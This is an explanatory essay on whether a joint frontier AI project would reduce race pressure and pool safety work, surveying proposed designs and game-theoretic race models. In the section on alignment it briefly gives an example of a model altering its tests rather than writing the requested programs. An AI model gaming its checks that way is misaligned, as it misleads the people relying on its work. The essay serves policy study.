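# Would a joint frontier AI project reduce race pressure and pool safety effort?

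## What a joint frontier project is and what is claimed for it

A joint frontier project is a proposed organisation in which several states or companies would develop the most capable artificial intelligence together, instead of competing to build it separately. No such project exists, but researchers have published several designs since 2023, drawing on institutions as different as CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and the F-35 fighter programme. Supporters expect that developers would have less reason to neglect safety, that the project could slow down when its models became dangerous, that scarce researchers and computing power would serve one effort, and that rival states would have a stake in the same outcome. Each of these expected benefits depends on an unstated assumption.

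### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building stronger ones. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei observed that four years earlier models could barely write a sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the code at the largest AI developers. Amodei runs one of those developers, Anthropic. Anthropic and its competitors OpenAI and Google DeepMind are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

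Building such models takes compute, meaning chips, data centres and the electricity to run them. Developers measure the compute used to build a model in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times as much as the company's GPT-2. Plans for a joint project tend to rely on controlling compute, because large data centres are far easier for a government to find than algorithms.

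Alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers intend. Suppose a company trains a model to write programs that pass a set of tests, and the model learns to alter the tests instead of writing the programs the company wanted. Preventing such failures can take money or time, or make the system less useful, and this burden is called the alignment tax. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) calls it a "safety tax" and gives a simple example. An AI system is more capable and sells better if its developer connects it directly to the internet, so a developer that keeps its system offline for safety gives customers a reason to choose a competitor.

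Race pressure is the incentive to develop faster or less safely because a rival might get ahead. It appears even in the rules that companies wrote to restrain themselves. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a "responsible scaling policy", a voluntary commitment to test its models for dangerous abilities as they grew. Miotti (2025) pointed out in *Taking control* that such policies let a company break its own commitments if it believes a competitor is running unacceptable risks. The pressure comes from the prize for arriving first, which is the profit, power or security that a developer expects from reaching a capability before its rivals. According to Quartz's summary, Amodei argued in a January 2026 essay that this prize is so great that we cannot trust anybody inside the race to slow it down.

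### Four designs

The strictest design is MAGIC, the Multinational AGI Consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed in October 2023. It is exclusive, meaning that its members ban frontier development outside the project. Member states would forbid all other training runs above a threshold, provisionally 10²⁴ FLOP, and would require cloud-computing companies to block them. Chip export controls would target states that stayed out or broke the rules. The threshold is a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4's training compute, so the ban would have stopped companies from repeating a run of that size.

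Inside the consortium, researchers would begin with models no more capable than existing ones and move on to stronger models only after proving these safe. Without such proof, they would stop building and wait. The United States and China could both champion the project, and every other country could join. Hausenloy and colleagues expressly left aside whether governments would agree to this.

The philosopher Will MacAskill gave feasibility much more weight in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note for the research organisation Forethought. He calls his design "Intelsat for AGI", after the satellite consortium that the United States and a small group of other countries founded in 1964. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to the chip industry: the Netherlands, Japan, South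 Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to settle most matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what aims to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The leaders of every founding country would also hold a kill switch for the project's data centres, in case the United States tried to take over the project.

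Members would stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project. The project would hire one or more existing companies to do the work. MacAskill would invite China to join, but not as a founder, because he presumes the US would not accept that. A country that stayed out but agreed not to train frontier models would receive cheap access to the project's AI, a share of its equity and a promise that members would not use AI against its sovereignty. A country that refused these terms would lose all AI-related trade.

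MacAskill prefers this project to the realistic alternatives. He thinks private companies under regulation would probably keep racing, whereas a project with at least a short monopoly would have what he calls breathing space. A project run by the United States alone might have that space too, but it could end in dictatorship. A project under the United Nations would be more legitimate but less likely to start. He also wants the project to run training three or ten times larger than companies otherwise would, so that it is decisively ahead. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks the ability to stop and start is worth it. His view is tentative, and he worries about bureaucracy, bad decisions and the concentration of power.

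In a paper written in 2024 and posted in 2025, Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield described a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and the leading Western companies that would not involve any ban. His closest analogy is the F-35 program, which the United States leads and allies help to pay for. The United States would make the decisions after consulting its partners, who could leave at any time. The partnership would start with one pilot model and grow if that went well. Chipmakers would then sell their best chips to it first, perhaps eventually to it alone, and other developers would find it easier to join than to compete. Belfield rules out Chinese membership because he thinks the risk of espionage and theft would be too high. He ranked the partnership above private and purely national projects for safety, but below both for feasibility.

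In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, sketched a civilian "CERN for AI" and put most emphasis on the order of its steps. Companies and countries would first build chips and data centres secure enough to resist theft by states. They would next pool their safety research and agree on a plan for going further. They would work together to build much stronger models only after that, and would distribute the benefits around the world. The project could grow by small reciprocal steps. For example, one company might commit 1% of its compute, another might match it, and the first might then go to 3%. Brundage hopes that every country will eventually take part, and thinks nobody can put off the question of China for long. Frontier development outside the project might remain legal early on.

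| Design | Exclusive? | Does China belong? | Does it build models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Yes, through a global ban | Yes, possibly as a leading sponsor | Studies models at the existing level first; builds stronger ones only after proof of safety |
| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | Yes for members; outsiders face a loss of trade | Invited, but not as a founder | Yes, with much larger training runs |
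| Allied partnership (Belfield) | No ban, but first call on the best chips | No | Yes, from the pilot onwards |
| CERN for AI (Brundage) | Not at first | Hoped for | Yes, after work on security and safety |

Among other designs, *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) takes ideas for running a joint lab from the laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. All four designs in the table would eventually build frontier models. A body that only studied other developers' models might do useful research, but it would leave those developers racing.

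### The idea inside the AI companies

A version of the idea appeared in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, before any of these designs. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions, so it promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This is a merger by one-sided promise, with no treaty or new institution. OpenAI did not say who would decide whether a rival was close enough or shared the right values, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements, so much depended on its own judgement.

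OpenAI later repeated the promise in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), three of its leaders went further and suggested that major governments could set up a project that many current efforts would join. They also suggested that everyone could instead agree to limit how fast AI capability grows each year. Such a common limit would bind developers but keep them separate, and it remains the main alternative to a merger.

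Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, neither repeated nor withdrew the promise in *Our principles*. He wrote only that he expected periods of collaboration with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

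Since then, the companies have pursued forms of cooperation that would keep their development work separate. At a lunch with G7 leaders in June 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI. The lunch ended without any binding result, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. In September Amodei called on the industry to slow down, Altman backed him, and OpenAI disclosed that it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies have since been planning a shared body for safety standards.

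### The four claims

The case that a merger would reduce corner-cutting goes like this:

1. A developer that falls behind loses some or all of the prize for arriving first.
2. Safety work costs time, money or capability, so a developer can gain ground by doing less of it.
3. Members of a joint project have no rival left to gain ground on.
4. Therefore they will do the safety work that competition now leads them to skip.

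All of this depends on the project having no serious rival. MAGIC would prevent rivals by law, while Belfield relies on a lead so long that rivals stop mattering. If an outsider (a state, company or secret programme that develops frontier AI outside the project) is close behind, the project is just a larger competitor in the same race. Belfield also makes an argument that would hold even without rivals. A company that moves fast endangers people who don't share in its profits, and it has little reason to count the harm to them. This ignored risk is called the hazard externality. A project that answers to several governments should ignore less of it, because more of the people in danger are their citizens.

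The claim about slowing down is often run together with the one about corner-cutting, but it needs different premises:

1. Near dangerous capabilities, developers will need time to test and repair their models before they build stronger ones.
2. A developer can safely take only as much time as its lead, the time by which it is ahead of its nearest rival.
3. A project that combines several developers, or bans the rest, has a longer lead than any developer has now.
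4. The people who govern the project will spend that lead on safety.
5. Therefore the project will slow down where separate developers would not.

MacAskill thinks that even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable. Brundage grants that the number and competence of outsiders would limit how long any delay could last. The argument depends most, however, on what the project's governors would do with a lead. It would allow them to wait, but they might prefer to use it to get even further ahead.

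For pooled talent and compute, the reasoning is closer to ordinary management:

1. Skilled alignment researchers and large amounts of compute are scarce, and rival developers divide them up and keep secrets from one another.
2. The same people and chips would produce more useful safety research together than apart.
3. The project would actually assign them to safety.
4. Therefore alignment would be further along when dangerous capabilities arrived.

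Brundage observes that the best security engineer and the best safety engineer each currently help only one project, which may not be the one with the most advanced models. The case for pooling their work depends on research going better together than apart. Yet Hausenloy and colleagues, who also propose a joint project, concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than a single centre, and suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories as a compromise. Pooled resources would not automatically go to safety either, and Brundage expects compute to move from safety research to stronger models once his proposed project reaches its scaling stage.

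The last claim concerns states that would otherwise be enemies of the project:

1. A state that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage from AI has reason to steal models, cut corners in its own programme or attack.
2. A share in the project's benefits or decisions gives that state something to lose by doing so.
3. The state believes that the project will still honour its share after becoming more powerful than any state.
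4. Therefore it will cooperate with the project, or at least leave it alone.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes an extreme version of the fear behind this argument. If AI development accelerated sharply enough, the first project to build AGI could in effect become the world's government, and states outside it might bomb its data centres to prevent that. MacAskill's design includes promises of equity and sovereignty to reduce this fear, but they would work only if rivals believed them, and nobody could enforce them afterwards. Belfield, who offers China no membership, argues more modestly that China would have less to fear from a joint project than from a purely American one, because Washington could hardly plan a surprise attack in secret if it first had to persuade its allies and several companies.

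### Why the evidence is indirect

No joint frontier project exists yet, so nobody can test these claims by observation, and Belfield noted in 2024 that no one had yet systematically evaluated the details of one. Founding a project would not fully solve this problem, because there would be only one case, with no way to observe what would have happened if the companies had stayed apart, and because the harm it is supposed to prevent is a catastrophe that has not happened.

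The existing evidence bears on individual premises. Formal race models and experiments with simulated races address whether competitors cut corners on safety and whether having fewer competitors helps. The conduct of AI companies shows which pressures they respond to, and measurements of the alignment tax show how much a developer could gain by skimping on safety. Aviation and nuclear power have decades of statistics on competition and accidents, though neither industry has had a reward for being first as large as the one AI developers expect. Case histories of past projects that were free to stop bear on whether a joint project's governors would use that freedom. Studies of research teams and projections of AI progress bear on pooling safety effort, while strategic theory and diplomatic history bear on whether rivals would trust a shared project. Some experts have also directly compared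 merging developers with placing them under a common binding limit. This comparison matters because a benefit that separate developers could get under such a limit is not a reason to merge them.

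## Formal models of how the number of competitors affects safety

Researchers have built several mathematical models of the claim that a merger would change developers' incentives so that they stop cutting corners. In each model, a few developers decide how careful to be, knowing that they lose ground to the others by being more careful. The modeller looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no developer would gain by changing alone, and calculates how dangerous it is with two, three or more developers. These models can't establish how real companies behave, but they show which assumptions must hold for a merger to help.

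In all the models below, a developer with no rivals is the most careful. The models' results differ when there are rivals, including on whether two developers are safer than five. This difference matters because a joint project might absorb only some of its rivals.

### When care costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined a race with very simple rules:

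1. Each of n developers has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ.
2. Each developer chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A developer's score is c − s. The highest score wins, and only the winner's AI gets built.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A developer receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works.

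The number e is called enmity. Bova, Müller and Harack explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) that an enmity of 0.4 means a developer regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. Enmity measures how much a developer loses by coming second, so it serves as this model's prize for arriving first. The maximum µ represents how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is small, a weak developer can overtake a strong one just by being careless.

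Suppose first that nobody knows how capable anyone is, themselves included. Every developer then chooses the same s and wins with probability 1/n. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e. The cost is an extra probability ε of disaster, but the developer only pays it when it wins, which happens one time in n. Developers stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

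s × e / µ = 1/n, so s = µ / (e × n)

The probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. With µ and e both equal to 1, two developers run a 50% risk of disaster and five run an 80% risk. Halving e, the enmity, lowers these risks to zero and 60%. A lone developer would choose complete safety because it would win anyway.

More rivals make the race more dangerous here because a developer gains as much from carelessness as before but is less likely to suffer for it. More rivals also raise the risk if everyone knows everyone's capability. The most capable developer then always wins, and its lead over the second limits how careful it can be. A larger field makes a close second more likely, so the risk (again with µ and e at 1) rises from 67% with two developers to 83% with five.

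The one exception is that more developers can lower the risk when each knows its own capability but not its rivals' and skill matters a great deal. Only weak developers take risks in this case, and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 5, the formulas give a 3% risk for two developers and 1.3% for five. With µ at 1, the risk is higher with five developers (72%) than with two (56%). At this level of enmity, adding developers lowers the risk only once it is down to about 5%, so the exception gives little reason to keep developers apart in a dangerous race.

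Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging groups to merge is the most useful way to reduce their number. They also mention joint projects as a way to reduce enmity, a separate effect that doesn't require a merger. Bova and colleagues study a "windfall clause", under which every developer promises to give a large part of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose two developers with an enmity of 1 each pledge half of the prize, and regard the donations as 40% as bad as a disaster. Their effective enmity falls to 0.625, and the risk under full information falls from 67% to 49%. If they pledged the whole prize, neither would gain anything by winning, and both would choose complete safety. However, the losers have to trust the winner to pay, even though the winner may by then be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

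The developers in this model all choose once, at the same time, so none can observe a rival and respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) make this criticism in *Racing to Ruin*. In their own model, two firms can observe each other, but competition still never stops development earlier than a monopolist would.

### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In that first model, safety sets a developer back in the race but uses no money or chips. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead assumes that each firm must divide limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival.

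If an industry has 100 units of compute and one firm holds them all, that firm has no competitors to race and can put a large part of its compute into safety. If four firms hold 25 units each, each puts a larger share into speed, so the same 100 units produce more speed and less safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. This is the result most favourable to a merger, because putting the compute under one owner improves safety without extra resources or a change in anyone's values.

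The model also has a critical market size. Once the number of firms exceeds it, so little goes into safety that the expected value to a firm of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, yet the firms keep racing. In an account by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explained that a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe even if it stayed out of the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This could explain why the heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions of dollars on it.

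The same cutoff determines whether giving firms more resources makes AGI safer. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. In a market with few firms, they can also make it safer, because each firm can invest in both speed and safety, but in a crowded market they make it more dangerous. Dziuda therefore favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Either a well-funded joint project or two or three well-funded companies would fit that advice.

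Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare "in some environments". They say the same of a cautious public entrant, a government project that competes with the firms but puts safety ahead of speed. Such a project would offer a safer route to AGI and lead its private competitors to be more careful. A joint frontier project might therefore do some good without absorbing any firms, as long as its rivals believed it would stay cautious.

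### When two competitors are the worst case

Polborn, one of these three economists, reached a different answer a year earlier in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In that model, a single developer is again safer than several, but three are safer than two, and ten are safer than three.

Each developer in this model decides how much freedom, x, to give its AI. More freedom makes the AI stronger, but beyond some unknown level it causes a catastrophe for everyone, so the risk depends only on the most reckless developer's x. A developer's chance of winning is its own x^α divided by the sum of x^α over all developers, where α measures how decisively a stronger AI beats a weaker one. A more careful developer can raise its x to match the most reckless one's without adding to the risk, so all developers end up choosing the same x.

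From there, a further step raises the chance of catastrophe, which is as bad for a developer with nine rivals as for a developer with one. As Polborn puts it, "dead is dead". The step also raises the developer's chance of winning, but this gain shrinks as the field grows, because a small step is less likely to beat everybody. The gain is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of developers. This expression equals 0.25 for two developers, 0.19 for four and 0.09 for ten.

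Suppose the prize is worth a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, α is 30, and risk rises in proportion to x. Polborn's formula then gives a 42% chance of catastrophe for two developers, 35% for four and 21% for ten, while a lone developer would take no risk. This ordering holds as long as the prize is worth no more than the loss. The figures are for the safest equilibrium. Total recklessness by everyone is always an equilibrium too, because no developer can reduce the danger by being careful alone.

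Polborn disagrees with Armstrong and colleagues because their models make different assumptions about who can cause the disaster. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's AI gets built, so a developer's carelessness can hurt it only if it wins, which it probably won't if it has many rivals. Polborn assumes that every developer has an AI running and that any of them can cause a catastrophe, so a careless developer may destroy itself even if it would have lost the race. His assumption is closer to the present situation, in which several companies run frontier models at once, while Armstrong and colleagues' assumption fits a future in which the first AGI determines the outcome.

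If Polborn is right, a partial merger could do harm. In his example, combining four developers into two would increase the risk from 35% to 42%, and the whole benefit would come from merging the last two. That merger would probably also be the hardest, since the last two might be an American-led project and a Chinese one.

### What a month of delay has to be worth

Armstrong and colleagues and Polborn use safety levels with no natural unit, whereas the economist Li Gan measures race pressure in months. In Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the race spans what he calls the takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate AI engineering and ends when it surpasses top human experts in every field. Each developer chooses a research share, the fraction of its compute it spends making models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

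Danger comes both from using a powerful model and from each step up to a stronger one. Safety research reduces both dangers, and its findings carry over to later models, so a slower developer reaches each level of capability better prepared. It also spends longer at each level, which adds some danger. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. A cumulative hazard of H means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). If V is 5%, an extra month lowers H by 0.05.

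Whether a developer accepts the month depends on what it would give up:

1. There are N identical developers, and each one's models carry 1/N of the industry's hazard. If one developer alone waits a month, the hazard falls by V/N.
2. Waiting postpones its payoff. At a discount rate of r per month, this costs r.
3. Waiting also worsens its odds of winning the prize. Each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ, so κ measures how much the market rewards arriving early. The loss is κ, times the probability that the developer was not already going to win, (N − 1)/N, times the share of its expected payoff that comes from the prize, π.
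4. It therefore accepts the month only if V/N is at least r + κπ(N − 1)/N. Multiplying by N gives the condition V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan calls the right-hand side a hurdle. Its first term, Nr, is the sum of r, the ordinary impatience of any decision-maker, and (N − 1)r, the hazard externality. The externality arises because a developer keeps the full benefit of its own speed but counts only 1/N of the danger that the speed adds. The second term, κ(N − 1)π, is the incentive to take the prize from rivals. It grows with the number of rivals, even though the industry as a whole wins the same prize however fast it goes.

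Gan sets r at 0.25% a month, or 3% a year, and κ at 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds by 2.5. The prize is worth three times what each developer keeps win or lose. With three developers, π is then one half, and the hurdle is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of developers and includes the probabilities of catastrophe that Gan reports.

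| Developers | Impatience | Hazard externality | Pull of the prize | Hurdle, % a month | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 0.25 | 0.75 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 81% |
| Three | 0.25 | 0.50 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 75% |
| Two | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 53% |
| One, or several under a common limit | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 6% |

With four developers, each puts 95% of its compute into research, the most it can, and the takeoff period lasts less than 15 months. With three, the share is 50% and the period lasts 18 months, and with two, the share is 11% and the period lasts almost 28 months. In the last row, research falls to 0.06% of compute and the takeoff period lasts 69 months. Compute doubles every six months in the model, so even a tiny share eventually supports a lot of research, which keeps the period from lasting longer.

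Gan calculated the last row for separate developers under a "common rule", a binding limit that sets the same research share for all of them. The formula gives the same hurdle when N is 1. His 6% therefore supports a common limit as much as a merger, and the model gives no reason to prefer either.

### How much of the result comes from the inputs

The 75% in the table is an assumption that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. He scaled the hazard to match it. He also assumed that three racing developers would spend half their compute on research, and set κ, which governs the pull of the prize, to make this their best choice. The model therefore can't show that the race is dangerous or that the prize drives it. It does show that if developers race that fast despite that much danger, impatience and the hazard externality are far too weak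 to explain it.

A common limit reduces risk by much less when the starting risk is lower. In Gan's second case, three racing developers run a 25% risk and a common limit reduces it to 3.8%, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Below a starting risk of about 12%, the prize isn't needed to explain developers' behavior, because they would choose to spend half their compute on research even without it. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%. At those levels of risk, ending the contest would do little to slow developers down.

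The result also depends on delay being useful. Gan assumes that a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by almost two thirds. He derived this from a judgement by the AI Futures Project that a government cap on risk could reduce it from 75% to 40%. If safety researchers learned nothing during the delay, V would be negative, because going slower would only prolong exposure to the hazard. Neither racing developers nor a merged project would then have reason to slow down.

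The table is also based on the assumption that the industry's total hazard at a given research share is the same for two developers as for four, so each of the four carries less of it. Gan also tried giving every developer a fixed amount of hazard, however many others there are. This seems more realistic, since a company's model does not become less likely to escape control because another company has built one. The pull of the prize then peaks at three developers. With Gan's numbers, the hurdle is 7.5% for two developers, 8.3% for three and 8.0% for four, so research shares can fall as developers are added. Total risk still rises in every case that Gan calculated, from one developer to five, because there are more dangerous models. A merger would still help, but mainly by reducing the number of places where something could go wrong.

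### Slowing the race without a merger

Because the hurdle has separate terms, Gan can remove either the prize or the hazard externality and leave the other in place. If arriving early no longer improved a developer's chance of the prize, three separate developers would cut research to 0.33% of compute and the risk would fall from 75% to 12%. Sharing the prize equally would have the same effect in this model, which agrees with Bova and colleagues' finding on the windfall clause. If each developer instead counted all of the hazard from its own research but still competed for the prize, the risk would fall only to 33%. The two forces multiply each other, so the share of the gap between racing and a common limit that Gan attributes to the prize depends on the order in which he removes them. The prize accounts for 91% of the gap if he removes it first and 39% if he removes it second. In the lower-risk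 case, the figures are 69% and 20%.

Full publication would remove both forces. If every developer immediately published every discovery about making models more capable, none could get ahead, so none could win the prize by moving faster. Each developer's research would also advance a single shared frontier, bringing forward everyone's arrival and raising everyone's hazard in the same proportion. A developer would therefore weigh the full danger against its own impatience. The hurdle would fall to r, and research would slow to the same pace as under a common limit.

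Gan presents this as a benchmark, not a proposal. A company that published a few months late would have a few months' lead, and secret research would bring back the reason to hurry. Foreign rivals, whom he leaves out, could also read the publications. Someone would also have to make companies publish. A joint project could require it of its members, which may be one of the better arguments for having one.

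Cooperation on safety alone does much less. If all three developers raised safety research from 5% to 25% of their compute, they would respond by putting all of the remaining 75% into capability research, and the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%. Under a common limit, the same safety effort would reduce it to 4%. Developers would also offset part of the benefit of more productive safety research. If the same effort yielded a quarter more knowledge, the risk would be 63% at an unchanged speed, but developers would speed up, raising it to 66%. Plans that pool safety research while leaving the companies to compete on everything else could therefore lose some of their benefit to faster development.

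Restraint by one developer also has a weak effect. If one of the three adopted the research share of the common limit, the other two would slow from 50% to 35%. The risk would fall to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as a limit on all three would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that one firm's credible promise will slow the rest, but Gan finds that the reaction depends on the size of the prize. If the prize is small compared with what developers keep anyway, rivals speed up when one developer slows slightly.

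### What the merged project is assumed to be

In all of these models, a full merger helps because it replaces several decision-makers with one that has no internal rivals. In Gan's version, that decision-maker also takes into account all of the hazard to its members. An actual joint project would have to be designed to behave this way. If two companies hired under MacAskill's design competed inside the project for the next contract, or if each member state pushed for the research that suited its own industry, members would again have some prize to compete for and would again ignore some of the risk they impose on each other.

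Even a perfectly united project would take into account only the hazard to its members. Gan assumes that developers care about their own future profits, and he leaves out the public's losses. A merger of companies would therefore remove the hazard externality that falls on other developers but leave the part that falls on the public. Belfield may well be right that governments would take more of the public's hazard into account, but that effect would depend on who governs the project rather than on the number of competitors.

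A merged project would also still be impatient. With a hurdle of 0.25% a month, it accepts some risk to arrive sooner, which is partly why the risk in the last row of the table is 6% and not lower. Gan's 0.25% covers only ordinary financial discounting, and a real project might be much more impatient. If its governors would not delay arrival by more than a year, their best option would be a 30-month takeoff period with a 47% risk. If an election timetable or fear of a foreign programme made each month saved worth 5% to them, they would choose the same 11% research share as two racing developers and run the same 53% risk.

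## Formal models of a joint project that still has rivals

A merger of American and allied companies would leave at least one large rival if China stayed out. Even if every major state joined, the members could not be sure that nobody was building frontier models in secret. In Gan's model, two equal developers still run a 53% risk. A real project might face a lower risk if it were well ahead of its remaining rival. The first two claims therefore depend on how long the project's lead would be, how the rival would react to the merger, and how much each side could see of the other's work.

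### A longer lead or a faster rival

Hadshar and Davidson examined a merger of all Western AGI developers in the Forethought research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated 2025). In favour of a merger, they argue that pooling all Western compute should speed up American development and so lengthen its lead over China. The longer lead could let the United States go more slowly between human-level AI and superintelligence, when they think safety work is most valuable.

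However, a merger could also change the rival's speed. China might respond by merging its own developers, and might do so faster and more efficiently. It might also blockade Taiwan to slow the American project. The American project might lose time to bureaucracy and innovate less than several separate companies would. Even with a longer lead, the project might not pause, because stopping at the crucial moment would be politically harder if the government had justified the merger by the need to beat China.

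Theft shortens the lead, because a rival that steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can skip the work of building it. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could call on the government's best protection. It would also be a more tempting target, so attacks might be more serious and begin earlier. Hadshar and Davidson think that the weights would become harder to steal but that China would try harder to steal them, and they can't tell which effect is larger.

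Overall, they think nobody should be confident that a merger would be good, and their best guess is that it would probably be net bad, mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project with no Western competitor and close ties to the US government would make a coup or a permanent dictatorship easier, and they had seen no safeguards that looked nearly strong enough. They also expect the benefits to be small, because they think the race with China would probably intensify, regulation could restrain separate Western companies, and companies sometimes compete to be safer as well as faster.

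They offer no numbers for any of this, and their prediction about China is a judgement. The objection about power is weaker against a design like MacAskill's, which gives other governments votes and a kill switch. Their point that a merger gains time only if it speeds up the project more than it speeds up the rival applies to any project that leaves China out.

### When danger restrains two rivals

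A rival that stays outside need not race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, worked out when two self-interested developers would hold back without any agreement or government. They write about companies but think the results might apply to the United States and China, so one of the two could be a joint project and the other an outsider. The model works like this:

1. Each developer chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) and can change it at any time.
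2. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is slower than full speed.
3. There is no danger while the leading developer's capability stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that line, there is some chance each year of a disaster that ends both developers' profits for good.
4. A developer's profits grow at a rate α with its own progress and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

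The developers can race, which means going at full speed forever, or pace themselves, which means advancing along the safety line together. Each year of pacing costs a developer 1 − g units of progress. If both hold back, each gives up profit growth of only (1 − g)(α − β), because its rival's slower progress makes up part of the loss. If the leader holds back while its rival keeps racing, it gives up (1 − g)α. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two costs with the yearly hazard of disaster:

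- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), both developers race, because even joint restraint costs more than it saves.
- If the hazard lies between the two costs, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not, because a leader gains by slowing down even against a rival that never does.

Suppose α is 20% a year, β is 15%, safety research moves at half of full speed, and the hazard is the same at any distance beyond the safety line. Then the developers race if the hazard is below 2.5% a year and pace themselves if it is above 10%. Between those rates, the outcome depends on what each developer expects the other to do.

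In this middle range, a joint project with a lead would have to slow down and let its rival catch up to reach the pacing equilibrium, after which the two would advance together. It would therefore give up the lead that the merger was supposed to provide. In one numerical example, a leader that waits for a rival that keeps racing anyway earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. Even this small loss makes racing the rational choice if the leader distrusts its rival.

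A joint project could still make restraint more likely if its governors counted harm to the public, because they would accept restraint at lower levels of danger. Faster safety research would also help, because keeping to the safety line would then slow the project less. Raising the speed of safety research from 50% to 75% of full speed would halve both limits in the example, to 1.25% and 5%. However, if capability is already far beyond the safety line, a leader that would otherwise pace itself keeps racing, because waiting for safety research to catch up would take too long.

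### Seeing what a rival has

These results assume that each developer sees the other's progress immediately. In practice, a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay of L years before a rival can see a new capability. A developer that secretly switches to full speed then gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond, and it keeps that lead even if the rival races from then on.

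Pacing fails whatever the delay in the low-hazard range, can survive any delay in the high-hazard range, and survives only up to a maximum delay in the middle range. With the same illustrative numbers and a discount rate of 10% a year, their formula gives a maximum of about 11 months if the hazard is 3% a year, and nearly five years if it is 5%. So the less dangerous the developers believe AI to be, the sooner they need to find out about each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators, such as staff of the testing organisation METR, inside AI companies. A joint project could require this of its members, but a foreign government might not admit evaluators to its own programme.

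In their earlier *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh studied a different decision, in which stopping is permanent and removes all further danger. A developer that stops first has to wait for its rival to notice. If noticing takes too long, an endless race becomes self-sustaining, and disaster is then certain. If it is fast enough, both developers eventually stop, and how long they overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

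In the paper's worked example, endless racing becomes possible at an average delay of 15 years, if the discount rate of 0.1 means 10% a year. That figure depends on a high hazard of 1 a year, which means a 63% chance of disaster every year. With a hazard of 0.6, the formula gives seven years.

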